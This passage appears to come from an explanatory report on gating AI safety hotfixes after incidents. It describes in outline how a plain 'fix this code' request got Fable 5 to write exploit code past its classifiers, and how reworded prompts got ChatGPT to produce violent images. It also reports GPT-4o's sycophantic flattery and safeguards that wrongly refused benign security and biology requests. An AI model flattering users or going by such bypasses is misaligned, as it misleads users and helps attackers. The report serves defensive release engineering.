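Google DeepMind runs these attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, so each new version has a baseline. Many defences that had done well on its fixed test set failed when the attacks changed slightly. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so an operator should repeat the attack tests after a general upgrade, even if nobody has changed the safeguards.

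Shi and colleagues also report that training on attacks can make a model harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks. They present this as a reply to studies, such as the one by Tsipras and colleagues, that found a loss of ordinary accuracy. They don't claim that the trained model is truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack.

A loop can still produce a patch that mainly resists the attacker used in that loop. He and colleagues found that an automated attacker tends to repeat whatever works, so thousands of generated attacks may contain only a few techniques. Their training method gives the attacker an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. It also trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's task, which doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack. In tests with six adaptive attack methods, the average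 attack success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no method reached 10%.

If the attacker that supplied the training data also runs the final test, that test may be little better than one on a random split of the data. The operator should therefore reserve at least one attacker for the final test, such as a program that searches in a different way or a team of people who haven't seen the training attacks.

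## What happened when real systems were patched after an incident?

Operators rarely publish the scores that a release gate would use, so most of what outsiders know about a fix comes from the company that made it. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026 because of a US government order, and publicly explained what it had changed before bringing it back.

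### The Fable 5 bypass

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The main difference is that Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including guard classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Anyone who got past them might gain abilities that Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly.

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that one outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests. It also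 describes an internal test in which the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although the testers did not try to evade the classifiers.

Amazon's technique was much plainer than most jailbreaks. Anthropic's statement describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Techzine, a trade publication, reports that the prompt was "fix this code". Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A test of known jailbreaks could easily miss this technique because the request looks like ordinary maintenance, in which a programmer also has to find flaws before fixing them.

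### A dispute about severity

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the government used export controls as a last resort.

The order itself rested on two broader grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies them as a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule covering exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter named China and Russia among those countries, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic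 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". The company therefore had no published target for a fix, such as a share of attacks the new safeguards had to block.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Techzine also judged the bypass minor, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

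The comparison between models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because someone could have used the same prompt on harder software. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things:

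- how much the attacker gains over existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated rating but may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before that date would have rated highly if no other tool could find it. It would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

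By this standard, Amazon's technique would rate at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison is right, and much higher if Sacks is right. The scale shows that they disagree about how much an attacker would gain, but not who is correct. An operator also needs that figure, as the harm of one attack, to decide how many errors on ordinary requests a fix may add.

### The deliberate safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to treat four kinds of security request differently.

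| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
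| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the classifier blocks some by mistake |

"Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders. The classifiers block many low-risk requests because Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some that are probably harmless, accepting a higher false refusal rate to miss fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, which is different from the margin on clean accuracy in a release gate. It made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

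The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. Suppose a guard gives clearly dangerous requests harm scores of 0.80 or more, but blocks everything that scores at least 0.50. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 0.20 would let through requests that normally score between 0.50 and 0.70, but the clearly dangerous ones would still score at least 0.60 and be blocked. An attacker would have to lower a clearly dangerous request's score by more than 0.30 to get it through. However, the guard also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.50 and 0.80, even when nobody is attacking.

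Anthropic says that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 were minor ones of this kind. They got requests past classifiers that should have blocked them, but only requests in the safety margin or the ambiguous area just beyond it.

This makes the incident set hard to label. If Anthropic's view is right, it was correct to block most of Amazon's prompts, even though the company considers the work routine and defensive, because blocking it keeps attackers further from dangerous requests. Incident accuracy would then measure how well the hotfix enforces this safety margin, and a high score would not mean it prevented much harm.

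### What Anthropic changed and who tested it

Anthropic trained the improved classifier, with the government's help, to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied the prompt. Supporting that claim would take 299 attempts, all of them blocked, and even that result would reveal little about new variants if the prompts all used nearly the same wording.

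An outside body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the controls, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company. But Anthropic gives no figures from the tests, and news coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the verdict without adding any. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which a request to fix some code got past, so the same praise for the new ones is weak evidence of how much the hotfix improved them.

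The government's decision to lift the controls is further evidence that officials were satisfied. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which refers to an evaluation of the diversion risks that the two models "now" presented. Diversion risk concerns who might obtain the models' abilities, and a better classifier is only one way to reduce it. Four days earlier, the government had let a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the protection came from restricting who could use it.

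### What the fix cost

Users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much even before the hotfix. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying that the model refused anything loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

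The new classifier added to this by flagging more routine coding and debugging. Both are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so by the company's own definition most of the extra flags are mistakes. Anthropic didn't say how often they occur. The launch figure doesn't help much because it averages over all sessions, and programmers probably trigger a security classifier far more often than other users.

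Without a rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the hotfix would have met a particular margin. Comparing it with the launch version, the usual baseline, was also less relevant here because the suspension had taken that version offline. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks, had stayed available throughout. Programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier blocked were therefore about as well off as during the suspension, and everyone else got Fable 5 back. The hotfix was clearly better than the suspension, but worse for programmers than the launch version by an unknown amount.

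A later figure gives some idea of the size of the problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on September 1, says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards than on Fable 5. It also calls this 60% fewer false positives. The two descriptions agree only if all the interventions that disappeared were mistakes, but some disappeared because Anthropic changed its policy to let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities.

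The figure also doesn't show how many errors the June hotfix added. If the comparison is with the patched Fable 5, the new intervention rate is 0.4 times the patched rate. Programmers would then see fewer interventions than at launch only if the hotfix had raised the rate less than 2.5-fold. Anthropic hasn't published the size of that increase.

The wait seems to have had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

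The policy change also affects how Anthropic can use its records of the incident. In June, it trained a classifier to stop a technique that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. By September, it allowed Fable 5.1 to identify them, though the safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits. If Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on an incident set with the June labels, some permitted answers would count as failures. An operator that uses old incident sets to check later releases therefore has to review the labels whenever it changes what the model may do.

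### What the fix missed

The reported technique still draws out some information in a small fraction of cases. Anthropic has not published a success rate for altered versions of the technique. That measurement would best show whether the new classifier had learned more than the wording of Amazon's prompts. Anthropic did start a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1 and the security company Gray Swan to run automated attacks on it. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest level on its five-level scale, so testers may have found less serious jailbreaks.

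### A biology classifier launched too broad on purpose

Fable 5 also has a biology classifier, which Anthropic narrowed on August 7. No attack prompted the change, so it was not a hotfix, but it shows the other half of the same approach, which is to launch with a strict guard and then make it more precise.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous work is often hard to distinguish from useful work. For example, researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Building a precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, even for people who had no interest in biology.

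After the launch, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

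Fallbacks include correct blocks as well as mistakes, so this drop in fallbacks isn't the same as a drop in the false refusal rate. But Anthropic says it still blocks dual-use research, which suggests that most fallbacks before the update were for harmless questions.

The announcement of Fable 5.1 describes the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Total fallbacks could therefore have fallen by less than 85%. If 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks had been for such questions and the other 200 for research, cutting the first group by 85% would remove 680 fallbacks, or 68% of the total.

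Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, but it gave no detection rate for either version. A drop in fallbacks can't confirm the improvement by itself, because raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced them.

### ChatGPT's image safeguards

Mindgard, a British company that looks for flaws in AI systems, revealed the weakness in ChatGPT's image safeguards. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard's researchers slightly changed an instruction already circulating widely online. ChatGPT responded with graphic images of violence, some sexualised. The BBC reviewed examples made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the instruction looked innocent and didn't specify what the images should contain.

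Mindgard told OpenAI about the prompt in May 2026 and says it first got an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but minor changes could get around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing images.

Neither fix came with published test results. OpenAI did not report what share of attacks the new safeguards block or how many harmless image requests they refuse, so their effect on ordinary use is unknown. OpenAI also did not say in its statement whether they stop altered versions of the prompt. The evidence that the fixes failed comes mainly from Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing and so benefits from attention to such flaws.

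If Mindgard is right, this is patch overfitting, and the innocent wording helps to explain it. A filter that reads only the request has almost nothing harmful to detect in such a prompt, so a quick fix will tend to match its particular phrases. A classifier that inspects the finished image can detect the violence more easily, because it is visible however the user worded the request. OpenAI already had several layers of safeguards, and it isn't clear from the report which failed or which the company changed.

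A release gate could have caught this by measuring the attack success rate on held-out variants of the prompt. A clean set for the same fix would need requests that are vague in the same way but lead to harmless pictures, and legitimate requests for scenes from history, news or medicine.

Mindgard also described an older problem, in which ChatGPT could put real people's faces into fake nude images. OpenAI said it had dealt with this, but the researchers said another method still worked and supplied a new example.

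### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo had to fix a dangerous fault in driverless taxis that were already on the road, though nobody had attacked them. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a case in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year.

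Waymo changed the driving software in November and filed a formal recall in December, which covered about 3,000 vehicles. For a driverless car, a recall can mean just a software update. Waymo said its updates had improved the cars' behaviour around buses, but the school district said the problem wasn't solved. According to the district, five of the violations had happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo declined. More violations followed the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, began its own inquiry.

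This check was unusually strong because the bus cameras recorded how the updated cars behaved in real traffic, and the district that owned the cameras had no stake in the fix appearing to work. Most operators of language models have no comparable check, because people who get past a patch rarely report it.

Such a fix is also hard to test before release because the failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an updated car passes fewer than one in 500 stopped buses, the company would need about 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation. Simulation can supply that many, but only for situations engineers think to include.

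The gate for this fix also needs a clean set. A car could avoid every violation by stopping for any large yellow vehicle, but it would then stop behind parked buses and lorries and block traffic.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well in its release tests, but releasing it was still a mistake. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It flattered them, agreed with poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The fault came from ordinary training, and no attacker was involved.

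In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

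OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the model's flattery, and then began restoring the previous version of the model on April 28. The full rollback took about a day. Users lost whatever the update had improved, but the rollback carried less risk than a newly trained fix because the company already knew how the old version behaved with millions of people. The rollback also restored the old level of flattery, which may not have been low, so the company still needed a way to measure flattery.

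The trial with users could not fill that gap because it counted approval as a sign of quality, and the fault made people approve of worse answers. A larger trial would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong decision. The only warning came from testers' comments, which had no fixed role in the decision. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the numbers looked good.

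## How should the gate be run when hours matter?

When OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt first and then restored the old model. An operator under attack can similarly contain the harm temporarily, then repair the weakness.

Containing the attacks and repairing the model are separate decisions. A containment step can be crude as long as it works quickly and the operator can undo it. A repair may stay in place for months, so it has to pass the release gate. If releasing the hotfix is the only way to stop the attacks on the image-sharing site, about four more attacks get through for every hour of testing. If a temporary block already stops most of them, the engineers have time to test.

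Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends containing an incident before anyone knows its cause, and having at least one containment step that staff can carry out within 60 minutes. Microsoft points out elsewhere that speed matters because a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one.

### Ways to buy time

| Step | Speed | Cost to ordinary users | Ease of reversal |
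|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day, if the operator kept that version ready | Everyone loses the later improvements | Easy, but the newer version still needs a repair |
| Switch off the affected feature | Minutes | High for people who use it, none for others | Easy, unless other features depend on it |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Minutes, if the routing already exists | Worse answers to some requests | Easy, and the operator can do it gradually |
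| Block the attackers' accounts | Minutes | Low, apart from mistaken blocks | Slow for mistaken blocks, since each needs a review |
| Add a broad temporary filter | Minutes to hours | Many wrong refusals | Easy if the filter is separate from the model |

A rollback helps only if the earlier version resists the attack, and it brings back any weakness the newer version fixed. Blocking accounts does little if attackers can open new ones for free. A weaker model may be vulnerable to the same attack, but its answer should be less useful to the attacker.

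The image-sharing site could also hold suspicious uploads for a person to check, so that ordinary users face a delay instead of a refusal. If its temporary filter flagged 1% of uploads, reviewers would get 10,000 images a day, which would take about 28 hours to check at ten seconds each.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists steps for other kinds of system. An operator can clear a chatbot's memory, cut off a suspect source of documents, or disable an agent's tools. The framework also recommends saving copies of the evidence first, including the model's weights. Without those copies, the operator may have no baseline to compare the hotfix with.

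Narrow restrictions often need preparation. The US order on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. RockCyber, a security consultancy, advises operators to agree in advance which restrictions staff may impose, from limits on particular users to a complete shutdown, so that containment doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

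### A two-stage gate

The quick stage determines whether a hotfix is safe enough to try on a small share of traffic, and the full stage determines whether it can stay. The percentages and times below are examples.

1. Freeze the baseline and the test sets. Save the model, its guard, its system prompt and its settings, along with the incident inputs and the original outputs. Write down the thresholds for both stages.
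2. Hold back one attack family. Train the candidate on the others.
3. Run the quick checks. Test the recorded attacks, the family held back, 1,000 clean inputs, and a small set from each critical group, such as medical scans.
4. Release the candidate to 1% of traffic, with stated rollback triggers. Keep the containment step running for everyone else.
5. Run the full checks within 72 hours. These cover the full clean set, the margin for each group, new variants of the attack, and adaptive attacks on the patched system.
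6. Renew, narrow or withdraw the fix. If nobody has made a decision by the deadline, the fix expires and the containment step covers all traffic again.

Holding back a family leaves the candidate untrained on a technique that attackers are already using. In the site's earlier test, the filter caught only 6 of 50 images with a faint grid when it hadn't trained on any. Once the engineers have the result for the held-back family, they can retrain on all four families, but the retrained filter is a new candidate and has to go through the quick checks again.

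### What 1,000 clean inputs can establish

With 1,000 clean inputs, the quick stage can't rule out that the upload filter's hotfix lowered accuracy by as much as 1.14 points, so it can't show that the hotfix meets a one-point margin. If the true drop is 0.4 points, the hotfix would pass a test with that margin less than 40% of the time. With a two-point margin, it would pass about 97% of the time, while a hotfix that lowered accuracy by two points would pass only about 5% of the time.

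A two-point fall in ordinary accuracy is about twice what the cost formula allows if one attack is as harmful as 100 ordinary errors. The quick stage can therefore justify a small release but not a full one. That fall would add about 20,000 errors a day across the whole site, but only about 200 on 1% of its traffic.

A random sample of 1,000 uploads contains only about ten medical scans. Even if the hotfix classifies all ten correctly, its true accuracy on scans could be as low as 74%. If the engineers add 100 scans that the baseline classified correctly, and the hotfix misclassifies none of them, it probably misclassifies fewer than 3% of such scans. That bound is far too loose to check the 0.05-point margin on scans, but the test would catch a hotfix that blocked most of them.

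Very small checks can also find severe damage from tampered training data. If a guard blocks 90% of harmless requests in JSON, the chance that it will allow three in a row is only one in 1,000.

The quick stage shows whether the recorded attacks now fail and gives a rough idea of how the filter handles one unfamiliar technique. It doesn't show how long the hotfix would hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

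### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate receives a copy of live traffic, but only the running system's decisions take effect. This can quickly give the engineers a much larger sample. The site receives about 42,000 uploads an hour, and the two filters disagree on about 2% of them, or 830. A sound test of the one-point margin needs about 3,400 uploads, which arrive in five minutes, and only the 70 or so on which the filters disagree need labels. However, traffic varies through the day, and an hour at night might include hardly any medical scans.

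Swanda and colleagues describe a Cisco platform that keeps several fixed versions of a guard available. New versions can run in shadow, and Cisco can return to an earlier one if a release goes wrong. Before releasing a filter rule, Cisco runs it against its stored prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate uses.

Shadow running works best when a system makes one decision about each input. A chatbot's users reply to the answer they see, so a shadow run can't show how they would have responded to the new model's answer. An agent in shadow mustn't send emails or spend money, which makes its longer tasks hard to test. Attackers also interact only with the old system, so their reactions to the new one remain untested.

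### Staged release and the quiet first day

A staged release gives the hotfix control over a growing share of traffic, such as 1%, then 10%, then all of it. Users can now complain about wrong refusals, and attackers can start looking for ways round the fix. But at the 1% stage, 99 of the site's 100 daily attacks don't reach the hotfix, so the containment step still has to stop them. The site should assign whole accounts to the new filter, because if it assigned each upload at random, an attacker could resubmit a picture until it reached the other version.

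Rollback triggers need to allow for chance variation in the block rate. Suppose the engineers expect the hotfix to block 3% of uploads, and they check the rate after every 1,000 uploads, which is about ten times a day at the 1% stage. A trigger set at 4% would go off by chance in about 3% of checks, or roughly one day in four. Raising it to 5% would nearly eliminate these false alarms and still catch a hotfix that had started blocking 10% of uploads.

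Other triggers can respond to a single event, such as a recorded attack getting through again. When a trigger goes off, the site should return to the baseline with the temporary block switched on, because the baseline alone would let the attacks back in.

A day without a reported attack is weak evidence that the fix works. If attacks arrive independently, the chance that staff see no successful attack is about

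e^(−*n* × *u* × *v*),

where *n* is the average number of attacks that reach the hotfix, *u* is the share it misses, and *v* is the share of successful attacks that staff notice. The table assumes that they notice half.

| Share of traffic | Attacks reaching the hotfix per day | Chance of a quiet day if the fix stops nothing | Chance of a quiet day if it stops 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 61% | 90% |
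| 10% | 10 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 100% | 100 | almost zero | less than 0.01% |

At 1% of traffic, even a useless fix would probably see no successful attacks on its first day. A full release is much more informative, but only because the site gets 100 attacks a day. If it got one a day, the first row would apply to the full release too. Attacks may also stop for a while because the attackers are working on something new. The engineers can learn more by sending recorded attacks and new variants through the live system themselves, which would also show whether the new filter is connected.

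### Block first or patch later?

When a single successful attack could be catastrophic, there is a strong argument for blocking broadly at once and narrowing the block later, because an operator can lift a block but may not be able to undo the harm. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

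Broad blocks also stop useful work, and they can last a long time. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's block on biology questions. In computer security, a broad block can weaken defences. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long believed that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. A temporary block therefore needs an expiry date and someone responsible for narrowing it.

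Peng and colleagues favour patching after the fact when each failure does little harm, but they think that relying on it alone may be inadequate when one answer could do great damage. Their benchmark assumes that the operator can recognise a jailbreak only after the model has answered. If 100 attacks succeed each day and the repair takes three days, 300 attacks succeed before it arrives. That may be tolerable if the attacks produce adverts, but a single answer with instructions for a weapon could do great damage, and the first success comes within about 15 minutes on average.

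An operator may get some warning before a dangerous attack. Peng and colleagues recommend rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and say monitoring works better if most of the people who find them mean no harm. Attackers may also test a technique on something minor, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous. But a careful attacker can skip that test, so neither source of warning can safely replace containment when the stakes are high.

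The two approaches are compatible, since one is for catastrophic failures and the other for minor ones. Choosing between them is difficult when nobody yet knows how much harm an attack can do, as in the dispute over Fable 5. A broad block that expires within days is probably better in such cases, because it limits the loss if the first estimate of harm is too high or too low.

### Safeguards outside the model

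Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many organisations should rely on safeguards around the model instead of training a robust one. They say robust training reduces accuracy and can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Their cost model uses the normal model's accuracy *A*, the share of inputs that are attacks *p*, and the accuracy lost through robust training *z*. An ordinary error costs *c*_n, and a successful attack costs *c*_a. Every attack beats the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model breaks even when

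*c*_a × *p* × (*A* − *z*) = *c*_n × (1 − *p*) × *z*.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this becomes *z* = *p* × *A*. A model with 95% accuracy that faces 1% attacks could then lose up to 0.95 points of accuracy. The upload filter has 94% accuracy and faces one attack in 10,000 uploads, so its limit is less than 0.01 points. But if an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to 0.93 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves borrowed money beyond the reach of the courts.

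Raff and colleagues suggest safeguards such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions. Retraining regularly can also help, because an attack may stop working when the model changes. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues say the office would have done better to register people in person and give them cryptographic keys.

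They argue in part that most companies are unlikely to face such attacks, which is little help to an operator that has just suffered one. Still, a hand-written rule or a stricter sign-up check can often go live long before a retrained model, and may be enough if the attackers have few other ways in.

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also describe an antivirus program that attackers could take apart on their own computers. The attackers found text that the program associated with safe files and added it to malicious ones. Sign-up checks can't stop someone who already has the whole program, and Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable options in that case.

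### What incident-response guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general guidance on security incident response, and newer guides adapt it to AI. For recovery, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring or retraining the model from a trusted version, testing it for robustness and bias, and checking performance and fairness against thresholds before full release. It also suggests trying to reproduce the attack and having a red team (people who play the attacker) test the fix. It advises then restoring service in phases, with extra monitoring and approval from senior staff at important points. These recommendations fit the two-stage gate well, but they don't specify how many attacks must fail or how far accuracy may fall.

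OWASP, a software-security organisation, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who may know little about generative AI. The guide broadly follows NIST's sequence of containment, eradication and recovery, with separate advice for attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers.

Microsoft recommends blocking known attacks in the first hour and related variants within a day, then repairing the classifier or model over the following days or weeks. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, it also recommends testing under varied conditions and having a watch period after each stage, with criteria for ending it.

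### Letting severity set the pace

An operator could use a severity score to decide which steps to take first. The image-sharing site, for example, could adopt these rules:

| Severity | Containment | Tests before the hotfix goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None, or block the accounts involved | The full gate |
| Medium or high | Add a narrow filter or restrict the feature | The quick stage, followed by a staged release |
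| Critical | Block broadly or shut down at once | The quick stage for a small trial, and the full gate before lifting the block |

Under these rules, higher severity speeds up containment, but the hotfix must still be tested. A weak repair does the most damage when it replaces a block that was stopping a catastrophic attack.

The operator still has to choose a suitable score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models, rates a jailbreak technique from 0 to 10. The rating depends 60% on how many subjects the technique works for and how dangerous the outputs are, and 40% on how many companies and models it affects, so a technique that works on every company's models scores higher. On Anthropic's draft scale, the same technique could score zero if other widely available models already give attackers the same help. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding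 whom to warn, but a single operator needs to know how much harm its own system would add, and Anthropic's score is closer to measuring that.

Anthropic intends each level of its severity scale to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise a jailbreak's rating if it would take a long time to fix or if attackers could combine it with another. A slow repair is a good reason to choose a containment step that ordinary users can tolerate for weeks.

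Governments may also want a say in the pace. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, called for a standing federal process to collect reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response.

Severity can also change during an incident. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores zero for discoverability. If someone posts it online, that score rises to the maximum, and a hotfix planned for the following week may have to start the quick stage that day.
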